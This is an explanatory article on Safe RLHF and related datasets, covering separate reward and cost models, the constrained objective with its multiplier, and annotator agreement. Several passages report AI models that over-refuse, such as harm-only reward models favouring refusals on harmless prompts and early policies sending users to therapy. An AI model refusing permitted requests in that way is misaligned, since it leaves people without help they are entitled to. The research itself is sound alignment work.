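# Separate reward and cost models in the safety fine-tuning of language models: strengths and limitations

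## What is decoupled preference modelling, and what problem does it address?

Decoupled preference modelling is a method for fine-tuning language models on human judgements. Paid annotators judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of a model's responses separately. Developers train a separate network to score each quality, then use both scores to train the language model further. In the usual alternative, single-preference training, annotators say only which of two responses is better overall. The best-known decoupled method is Safe RLHF, which a group at Peking University published in 2023.

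*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two responses to the request "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while Response B complies. The conference slides for the paper (*Safe RLHF*, 2024) show the opening lines of Response B, which recommend planning, patience and a strong mental state before moving on to the steps. The slides caption A "Safe but Helpless" and B "Unsafe but Helpful".

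An annotator asked to choose the better response will presumably pick A. The dataset then stores the prompt, the two responses and a label saying that A was preferred. The label would be the same if A had been a clear cake recipe and B a muddled one. It doesn't show that B answered the question more fully, or that the annotator noticed this and decided that the harm outweighed it.

The loss hardly matters for the serial-killer request, since almost everyone would judge it the same way. It matters more for less clear-cut requests. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A full answer helps a worried parent but might also help someone planning to hurt themselves. If one annotator prefers the full answer and another prefers a cautious one, the dataset holds two contradictory entries with no record of why they differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses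 the term "hidden context" for unrecorded influences of this kind, and proves that standard training on pairwise choices combines them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory in which a response's score reflects the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The trained network therefore carries a blend of the annotators' weightings of help against harm that nobody chose and nobody can recover from the data.

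Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have annotators compare the two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. B is more helpful because it is more complete and better structured, but A is less harmful. Annotators also label each response on its own as safe or unsafe. In this case, they label A safe and B unsafe.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the dataset whose annotation scheme Safe RLHF follows, defines helpfulness narrowly as the quality, clarity and relevance of the information in a response, whatever its consequences. Accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine therefore count as both helpful and extremely harmful.

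### From comparisons to a trained model

Both approaches build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and use it to generate several responses to each prompt. Annotators compare the responses, and developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. In the last stage, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

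The link between a comparison and a number is the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, a difference of 1, the formula gives about a 73 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

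Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent. A Bradley–Terry score can rank responses, but it has no natural zero, so it cannot show whether the better of two responses is acceptable. This is tolerable for helpfulness but a problem for harm, because the less harmful of two bomb recipes is still unsafe. The slides for Safe RLHF give this as the reason for a modified network, the cost model, which scores harm and uses the safety labels to set a boundary at zero, above which a response counts as unsafe.

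A policy that chases a learned score can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

The second term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice the penalty adds up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the policy produces a token to which it gives twice the reference model's probability, that token adds β times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69β. The choice of β varies a good deal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from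 Human Feedback*, set it at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty, while Dai and colleagues set it at 0.1.

With a reward model and a cost model in hand, developers have two numbers per response and must decide how to use both. Safe RLHF treats the decision as constrained optimisation, which means maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit:

$$\text{maximise average reward} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average cost} \le \text{threshold}$$

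The simpler choice is fixed weighting, in which developers subtract a constant multiple ν of the cost from the reward and maximise the result. Suppose training could produce either policy P, with average reward 5 and average cost 1, or policy Q, with average reward 3 and average cost −1. With the cost threshold at zero, the constraint rules out P, so Q is chosen even if P's reward is 50. Under fixed weighting, P scores 5 − ν and Q scores 3 + ν, so P is chosen whenever ν is below 1, or below 23.5 if P's reward is 50. Fixed weighting therefore lets enough helpfulness offset harm, which the constraint prevents, at least on average. Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a multiplier, λ, that rises and falls during training.

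### Where the idea came from

Researchers collected separate data on helpfulness and harmfulness before they trained separate models for each. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave their crowdworkers two tasks. In one, workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The core dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The researchers then trained a single reward model on both sets combined. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes two kinds of assistant that came out of this work: "helpful" models, trained only on the helpfulness data, and "HH" models, trained on both sets.

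Bai and colleagues had found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance on the other kind. Some of their early policies advised users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. They attributed this to over-optimising harmlessness while under-optimising helpfulness, because refusals score well on red-teaming prompts and are easy to learn. They also noted that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness, though their training used one combined score.

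It is less clear how far this tension calls for separate models, because larger reward models handled the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on the harm comparisons by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5 per cent in their largest (52 billion).

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the same Anthropic data, which they report is still downloaded over 28,000 times a month. They trained 54 reward models, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harm comparisons and some on both. Training on harm comparisons alone can make a model favour refusals even when it should answer. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the harm-only models favoured the right response 98.67 per cent of the time when a refusal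 was right and 5.76 per cent of the time when an answer was right. The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. All 54 were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so the result doesn't show that training on both kinds of comparison would also hurt large models.

A larger reward model would not solve the problem with the painkiller question. Even if it predicted annotators' overall choices perfectly, it would still reproduce their unrecorded weighting.

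The Peking University group published BeaverTails in July 2023. They took red-teaming prompts, many of them from Anthropic's collections, and generated several responses to each with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Annotators labelled each response for safety by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons of each kind. Ji and colleagues describe it as the first dataset, to their knowledge, to disentangle the two qualities. Given the earlier Anthropic data, this is true only in the sense that BeaverTails has both judgements for the same pair of responses. If the serial-killer pair had come up in Anthropic's red-teaming task, the data would have included only a harm comparison, with no sign that B was the fuller answer.

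Safe RLHF, published later in 2023 by an overlapping team, added the constraint from safe reinforcement learning, a field that studies how to maximise a return while keeping costs under set limits. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a further dataset from the group, with both "dual-preference" and "single-preference" annotations for the same pairs of responses. In the single-preference version, annotators make the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness themselves.

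### Three places to separate

As this history suggests, "decoupled" can refer to the question annotators answer, the networks developers train on the answers, or the objective used in the final stage of training. A system can separate helpfulness from harmlessness at one of these points and combine them at another.

In Anthropic's 2022 work, Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness but trained a single reward model on both. They suggest that this model may in effect have first sorted conversations into helpful and harmful kinds and then scored each kind by its own standard, which would be an unplanned form of separation. Fixed weighting, which Dai and colleagues run as a comparison, keeps the questions and models separate but combines the two scores into one before they are used to train the policy. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*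 (2026) starts from BeaverTails' two sets of comparisons and lets the developer set the weight on each, but, as its title indicates, it does not use a reward model.

| System | Question to annotators | Learned models | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-preference training | One, overall | One reward model | One score |
| Bai and colleagues | Two, in different conversations | One reward model | One score |
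| Fixed weighting | Two, about the same responses | Reward model and cost model | One blended score |
| *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* | Two, about the same responses | None | Two goals at chosen weights |
| Safe RLHF | Two, about the same responses | Reward model and cost model | Reward, under a limit on cost |

The choices are not fully independent, because a limit on cost requires a cost score, and a cost score requires somebody's judgement of harm. But distinguishing them matters when interpreting experiments. If Safe RLHF beats single-preference training, the gain might come from annotators giving cleaner answers, from using two networks instead of one, or from the constraint. Comparing the two complete systems can't show which of these is responsible.

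### What its proponents claim

Dai and colleagues' first claim is that asking separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness keeps the tension between the two from biasing annotators' feedback. An annotator who only has to say which response answers the question better does not have to decide how much a bad outcome should count. If this is right, annotators should agree more often on the separate questions than on a single question about which response is better overall.

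Proponents also say that separation makes the trade-off visible. BeaverTails argues that two rankings give a more nuanced view of a response and let developers weigh the quality of information against safety. With two scores, a developer can see whether a policy became safer by giving better answers or by refusing more, but only if both scores are accurate.

Dai and colleagues object to balancing reward and cost with fixed weights because developers must tune them by hand, which slows the move from one application to another. In Safe RLHF, the developer sets a limit on cost and the training procedure finds the weight. Whoever sets that limit decides how much harm to tolerate, a decision that annotators previously made implicitly, one pair at a time. The slides for Safe RLHF list "How to find a threshold?" as a separate question.

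## How are the reward model and the cost model trained and combined?

Dai and colleagues ran the whole Safe RLHF sequence, from annotation to fine-tuning, three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, the current language model generated three to six responses to every prompt, and was then fine-tuned to produce the model used in the next round. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the latest model themselves and added the successful prompts to the prompt set.

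### The reward loss

The reward model and the cost model both begin as copies of LLaMA-7B, the pretrained model from which Alpaca-7B was fine-tuned. A language model's final layer produces a score for every token that could come next. Dai and colleagues replace this layer with one that produces a single score for a prompt and a complete response.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the annotator found more helpful and $y_l$ the other one. Training the reward model $R$ means minimising

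$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all annotated pairs and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula in compact form. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the model puts the preferred response 1 point ahead, the pair adds about 0.31 to the total. A 3-point lead adds 0.05, and a 1-point lead for the wrong response adds 1.31.

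### The cost loss

The cost model $C$ learns from both the harm comparisons and the safety labels. Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, so a higher cost means more harm. The label $s$ is +1 if annotators called the response unsafe and −1 if they called it safe.

$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

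The first average is the same ranking term as in the reward loss. The second, which the reward loss does not have, pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below zero.

Suppose the cost model gives the serial-killer instructions a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.05 and the two label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of about 0.49. If both costs rise by 3, to 5 and 2, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the ranking term. But the refusal's cost is now positive, which counts as unsafe, so its label term rises from 0.31 to 2.13 and the total rises to 2.18.

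Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. They imagine a response $y_0$ to the same prompt that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. The probability that an annotator would find some response $y$ more harmful than $y_0$ is then

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

Labelling $y$ unsafe amounts to saying that it is more harmful than $y_0$, and labelling it safe amounts to saying that it is less harmful. Nobody has to write $y_0$ or know what it would contain. The comparison also allows a single cost to be converted into a probability, which is not possible with a single reward. If the model fits the labels well, a response with a cost of 2 has about an 88 per cent chance of being called unsafe by an annotator, and one with a cost of −3 has about a 5 per cent chance.

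The anchor at zero matters most when training averages costs over many prompts. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so a model trained on comparisons alone could add 10 to every score on one prompt and subtract 10 from every score on another. This doesn't harm the reward model, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response is best. But it would shift the average cost by an arbitrary amount, making a limit on that average meaningless. The safety labels prevent this by giving every prompt the same zero.

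The comparisons contain little information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe responses lies. In the first round, 13,687 of the 31,335 pairs consisted of two unsafe responses and 12,811 of two safe ones. Only 4,837 pairs, about 15 per cent, had one of each.

To test the effect of the label terms, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on only the first round's harm comparisons. It ranked 69.5 per cent of test pairs correctly and its costs matched 55.4 per cent of the safety labels, compared with 74.47 per cent and 95.62 per cent for the full cost model. Some of the gap on labels is unsurprising, since training only on comparisons does not fix the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. However, the researchers also found that the costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that they could not have picked a better cut-off. The improvement in ranking is more informative,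 because both models were trained on the same comparisons. The researchers attributed it to fitting the labels at the same time.

They also tried the opposite simplification, dropping the ranking and using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost. Fine-tuning against it improved harmlessness much less, probably because a classifier only has to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. It doesn't have to give a vague threat a lower cost than a detailed plan, so a policy that moves from detailed plans to vague threats may reduce its cost only slightly.

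### From every response to an average

After training both models, Dai and colleagues state an ideal goal, which is to maximise the average reward while every response to every prompt has a cost of zero or less, but they then abandon it. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that neural networks can hardly solve this problem because the condition covers every possible response.

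Read literally, the condition that every response be safe rules out every policy, because a language model normally gives at least a minute probability to every sequence of tokens, including harmful ones. Training also covers only a small sample of what the policy could produce. In Safe RLHF, the policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, and two safe responses do not prove that a third would be safe. However, a sample does give a usable estimate of an average.

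Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, $J_R(\theta)$ is the average reward and $J_C(\theta)$ is the average cost minus the threshold, so the constraint is $J_C(\theta) \le 0$. Both averages cover prompts as well as responses, so a very safe response to one prompt can offset a harmful response to another. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. With a threshold of 0, an average response may sit right on the boundary between safe and harmful, whereas a threshold of −3 requires a margin.

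### The multiplier

Gradient-based training cannot directly handle a rule of the form "stay below this line". It needs a single quantity to improve. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained problems, supplies one by adding the constraint to the objective with a weight λ:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The expression describes a game between two players. One chooses the policy to minimize the bracketed quantity, and the other chooses λ to maximize it. If the average cost is above the threshold, $J_C$ is positive, so the second player can make the quantity arbitrarily large by raising λ. The first player can prevent this only by lowering the cost. Once the cost is below the threshold, $J_C$ is negative, so the second player does best by setting λ to zero, and the first player can focus on increasing reward.

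Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. This reverses the order of play in the formula, which can in general change the answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer stays the same here, provided that the objective includes the KL penalty and at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold. The result is for an idealised policy that can take the form of any probability distribution, and a real network is less flexible.

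After each policy update, Dai and colleagues adjust λ by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

where α is a learning rate and $k$ counts the steps. They estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs. The third round began with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and a threshold of −3. Suppose the average cost at that point is −1. Although this is on the safe side of zero, it is 2 above the threshold, so $J_C = 2$. The logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and λ becomes $e^{0.08}$, or about 1.08. Under the first round's settings (α = 0.01 and a threshold of 0), the same average cost would have given $J_C = -1$ and λ would have fallen to 0.99.

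Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The extra factor of λ on the right comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln \lambda$ is $\lambda J_C$. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a simpler and more common rule, which changes λ in proportion to the violation and resets it to zero if it would turn negative. In the example above, that rule also gives 1.08.

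The two rules give very different results when λ is far from 1. If λ has dropped to 0.1 and the average cost is again 2 above the threshold, the common rule raises λ to 0.18 in one step, while the logarithmic rule raises it only to 0.1008. When λ is above 1, the logarithmic rule raises it faster than the common rule does. If the average cost stayed at −1 in the third round, ten steps would take λ from 1 to about 4 under the logarithmic rule, against 1.8 under the common rule. Safe RLHF's multiplier therefore rises slowly after a long safe stretch but quickly once a violation persists. In a real run, the policy responds to the rising λ, which should stop the increase.

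Neither rule removes the need for tuning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the initial λ and its learning rate. Large values can leave the trained system with a low reward, and small ones can let it break the constraint. Dai and colleagues changed the initial λ from 1 to 0.5 in the second round and back to 1 in the third, and they quadrupled α after the first. Instead of setting a fixed weight by hand, developers choose a threshold, a starting weight and a learning rate. The threshold refers to something they care about, but they have to find the other two by trial and error.

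In this step, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier λ, which is updated during training, with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit.

### How the scores reach the policy

Dai and colleagues update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The policy writes a response one token at a time, but the reward and cost models score only the complete response. Training therefore has to determine how much each token contributed to the scores.

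For this PPO relies on a value estimate, a running prediction of the score that the response will eventually get. If the reward turns out higher than predicted from some point in the response, the tokens there have a positive advantage and PPO makes them more likely. A clipping rule discourages it from changing any token's probability by more than about 10 per cent per update. Safe RLHF computes one advantage from the reward, $A_R$, and another from the cost, $A_C$. Leaving the clipping aside, it moves each token's probability according to

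$$\frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and the cost has six-sevenths of the total weight at λ = 6. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps updates at a similar size as λ grows. Without this, a high λ would also act as a higher learning rate.

A developer could instead subtract λ times the cost from the reward and run PPO on the result, which requires only one value estimate. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this when it fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a very small language model, with the reward and cost models that the Peking University group released. The drawback is that whenever λ changes, the score that the value estimate is supposed to predict changes too, so the estimate is out of date until further training corrects it. Separate estimates for reward and cost avoid this problem because the algorithm applies λ only when it combines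 them.

### The ideal policy for a fixed λ

PPO adjusts the model in thousands of small steps, which makes it hard to see what policy it is approaching. When λ is held fixed, that policy has an exact formula. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) derives it for a version of Safe RLHF that avoids reinforcement learning, and Chittepu and colleagues use the same result.

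Take one prompt and write $s(y) = r(y) - \lambda c(y)$ for the combined score of a response, where $r$ is its reward and $c$ its cost. The policy π should maximise the average combined score minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, s(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $s = \beta \log e^{s/\beta}$, the two sums can merge into one:

$$-\,\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}$$

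The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into one, which we can call $\pi^*$, and leaves a constant behind:

$$-\,\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

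$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Fine-tuning reweights the reference model's probabilities according to each response's reward minus λ times its cost. A response becomes more likely if this difference is high compared with other responses, so λ sets how heavily harm counts against reward. The strength β controls how strongly these differences change the probabilities. A response that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however good its scores.

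### A prompt with three possible responses

Suppose the reference model gives one of three equally likely responses to a prompt. The first is a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 4, the second is a safe partial answer with reward 1 and cost −1, and the third is a refusal with reward −1 and cost −3. Let β be 1.

At λ = 0 the combined score is just the reward, so the weights are $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^{-1}$, or 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. They sum to 10.48, so the harmful answer has a probability of 7.39/10.48, or about 71 per cent. At λ = 1 the combined scores are −2, 2 and 2, and the harmful answer's probability falls to about 1 per cent.

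| λ | Harmful answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 1.64 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.02 | −1.95 |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 11.9% | 88.1% | −0.76 | −2.76 |

At λ = 1 the refusal is exactly as likely as the safe answer, because its reward and its cost are both 2 points lower. Any higher λ favours the refusal. Raising λ from 1 to 2 mostly replaces useful safe answers with refusals. It barely changes the probability of the harmful answer, which is already close to zero at λ = 1.

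With a threshold of 0, the multiplier does not have to rise that far. The average cost reaches zero when λ is about 0.36, where the average reward is still about 0.95. The update raises λ when it is below this value, because the average cost is then above the threshold, and lowers λ when it is above this value.

This search has only one possible end point in the example because the average cost falls steadily as λ rises. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, under the ideal policy, raising λ never increases the average cost, and that the cost falls at a rate equal to its variance among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. If all the likely responses to a prompt have the same cost, raising λ makes no difference for that prompt. They also show that the best λ is either zero, if the policy meets the threshold without a cost penalty, or a value at which the average cost exactly equals the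 threshold. The constraint therefore lets the average cost rise as far as the threshold when that gains more reward, rather than making the policy as safe as possible.

A threshold can also be too strict. If it were −3 in this example, only a policy that refused every time would meet it. The ideal policy always keeps some probability on the other two responses, so its average cost would stay slightly above −3 and λ would rise without limit. Chittepu and colleagues rule out this case by requiring that some policy have an average cost strictly below the threshold. Dai and colleagues' threshold of −3 was less extreme than it would be in this example, since they plot the costs of their test responses on an axis from −20 to 20.

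The effect of λ also depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the value used in Safe RLHF, the formula gives the harmful answer a probability of over 99.99 per cent at λ = 0. That probability falls from 92 per cent to 8 per cent as λ rises from 0.15 to 0.25. When the KL penalty is weak, a small change in λ can switch the policy from one kind of response to another.

### Where actual training departs from the formula

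Dai and colleagues' implementation pursues a slightly different objective. In the published version, they subtract the KL penalty from the reward and also add it to the cost. After the combination and the division by 1 + λ, the ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda c(y)}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta}\right)$$

The penalty now grows with λ. In the example, with β = 1 and λ = 1, the harmful answer would keep a probability of 6.3 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, released by Dai and colleagues in October 2023, puts half the penalty in each place, which matches the simpler formula only when λ is 1. Because training adjusts λ until the average cost meets the threshold, the main practical consequence is that a λ from a real run doesn't mean quite the same thing as a λ in the textbook formula.

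Two further features of the training move the policy away from this ideal. During reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues also keep training the policy to imitate the example answers in the Alpaca dataset, with a weight of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. They then compare versions of the policy from different points in a run, using a small human evaluation and the learned scores, and keep one that has learned enough without over-optimising. λ may not have reached its final value by that point in the run.

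### What the pipeline costs

The first extra expense is annotation. Six responses to one prompt make 15 pairs. Single-preference training needs one judgement for each pair, while Safe RLHF needs two, plus a safety label for each response that involves checking 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues report about two weeks of annotation and one week of quality control per round, at a total cost of around 70,000 US dollars.

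Fine-tuning also needs more memory. Ordinary RLHF with PPO uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value estimate. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second value estimate. Dai and colleagues' cost model is as large as the policy, so its 7 billion parameters alone take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Du and colleagues count three models that Safe RLHF has to train (reward, cost and the final policy) and propose a method that trains two. Their count leaves out the value estimates, which also have to be trained during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues object to the reinforcement learning itself, which they say takes a lot of computation, is often unstable, and is even more complicated with a constraint.

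Computing time was a smaller burden at this scale. Each round of training took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight graphics processors, although Dai and colleagues put the cost of the training equipment at about 120,000 dollars. A single-preference project would also have had to pay annotators and buy hardware, so neither this figure nor the one for annotation represents the added cost of separate models.

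## Do annotators judge better when helpfulness and harm are asked about separately?

To test whether separate questions make annotators more consistent, Dai and colleagues had annotators give a single overall preference for pairs of responses from the first round of Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed on 61.65 per cent of these overall preferences, compared with 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety. Agreement was higher with separate questions, but some of the difference may come from the annotation rules rather than better judgement.

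### The annotation procedure

In the first stage of the BeaverTails procedure, an annotator checks a prompt and one response together against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The response counts as safe only if the exchange poses no risk in any category. A response to a harmful question can still be safe if it removes the risk, but "I agree!" is unsafe as a reply to an antisemitic remark. Factual mistakes matter only when they bear on safety, law or morality. Under Ji and colleagues' guide for annotators, a reply that confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a Ukrainian election is safe, but one that wrongly reassures someone about their salt intake is unsafe.

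In the second stage, annotators see the safety labels while they make the two rankings. When ranking helpfulness, they ignore law and morality and favor whatever will "get the job done". When ranking harmlessness, they must put every safe response above every unsafe one. Among safe responses, a bare refusal ranks below a reply that adds guidance, facts or legal background. Annotators who think a label is wrong can flag it for the researchers to recheck.

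Ji and colleagues adopted this design after their first one failed. For two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness in one pass. The annotators and researchers disagreed so much about what makes a reply to a harmful prompt harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable, and the researchers rejected every batch. They disagreed, for example, about how far a factual mistake makes a reply harmful and how a model should handle topics such as gun control. Moving the safety judgement into its own stage, with a yes-or-no question for each category of harm, raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 per cent. Both versions asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so this gain came from breaking harm into smaller questions.

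For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, each of whom had to match at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answers on a test. The annotation company checked every finished batch, and the researchers then inspected at least 10 per cent of it. They accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the sample. They did not require full agreement, partly because that might have imposed their own biases on the data.

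Separating the questions did not make them easier to understand. In early discussions with the annotation team, Dai and colleagues found that annotators could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and they wrote two guides to explain these dimensions. Calling a workable murder plan "helpful" goes against the ordinary meaning of the word, so annotators have to learn a technical definition before they can apply the label consistently.

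### What the agreement figures measure

Two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will agree half the time. A common correction for this takes the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed agreement. κ is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The table gives κ calculated from the published figures for Safe RLHF and for the larger BeaverTails release. Chance agreement is 50 per cent for the choices between two responses and 50.6 per cent for the BeaverTails safety label, since annotators called 55.36 per cent of responses unsafe.

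| Dataset | Judgement | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF | Safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | Safety label | 81.68% | 0.63 |

The correction leaves the order of the Safe RLHF figures unchanged, but all three values are low. The BeaverTails rankings fit less well with the claim that separate questions improve agreement. BeaverTails annotators followed the same scheme of separate questions, but agreed only about as often as Safe RLHF's annotators did on the single overall question. This shows that agreement on the same question can differ between projects by almost as much as the gain that Dai and colleagues credit to separation. It doesn't show that separation fails, because the two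 projects covered different sets of responses.

The rule that safe responses rank above unsafe ones may also have inflated the agreement rate for safety. If Dai and colleagues enforced it, annotators had no choice about how to rank the roughly 15 per cent of first-round pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and would almost always have agreed on them. They would then have needed to agree on only about 60 per cent of the rest to reach 66.53 per cent overall. Annotators asked for an overall preference might also have found the mixed pairs easy, so a fair comparison would exclude those pairs from both agreement rates.

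A deeper difficulty is that annotators may agree more on the helpfulness question because it leaves out the hard part, which is deciding how much harm should count against a good answer. Annotators would also agree nearly every time on which of two responses is longer, but their answers would be of little use. Proponents can reply that annotators should never have been making that decision about harm. This is a reasonable division of work, but it is a different claim from saying that annotators judge better. Two questions also create more room for disagreement. If agreement on one were independent of agreement on the other, two annotators would give the same answers to both only about 46 per cent of the time.

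Dai and colleagues also compared annotators' answers with their own. They approved at least 90 per cent of the sampled annotations when the questions were separate, but less than 80 per cent when annotators answered one overall question. The first figure partly reflects the acceptance rule, because the researchers returned batches below 90 per cent. Approval can also rise with practice. In the BeaverTails project, it started between 60 and 70 per cent and took two months to reach 88 to 92 per cent, with almost daily discussions between the researchers and the annotation company. If annotators had less training on the overall question, their approval rate would have been lower even if the question was no harder.

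Still, a drop of more than 10 points is the better evidence for asking about helpfulness and harm separately. A researcher and an annotator who agree that one response is more helpful and the other safer can still disagree about which is better overall, and a guide can settle this only by fixing the weight of harm in advance. Separate questions avoid this disagreement. Neither comparison shows whether they also help annotators notice harm.

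### Severity levels and suggestions from GPT-4

A safety label marks both an insult and instructions for a mass poisoning as unsafe, without showing which is worse. The harmlessness ranking doesn't separate them either, because annotators only rank responses to the same prompt. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, Ji and colleagues address this by adding three levels of severity and expanding the harm categories from 14 to 19. Minor harm causes slight discomfort or limited social impact, breaks no law and needs no outside intervention. Moderate harm can seriously injure or kill individuals and requires the authorities or professionals to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

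The levels are hard to apply consistently. In one of the guide's worked examples, a response advises a pupil to lure a classmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. Ji and colleagues rate this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, but such an assault plainly breaks the law and so falls outside their own definition of minor harm.

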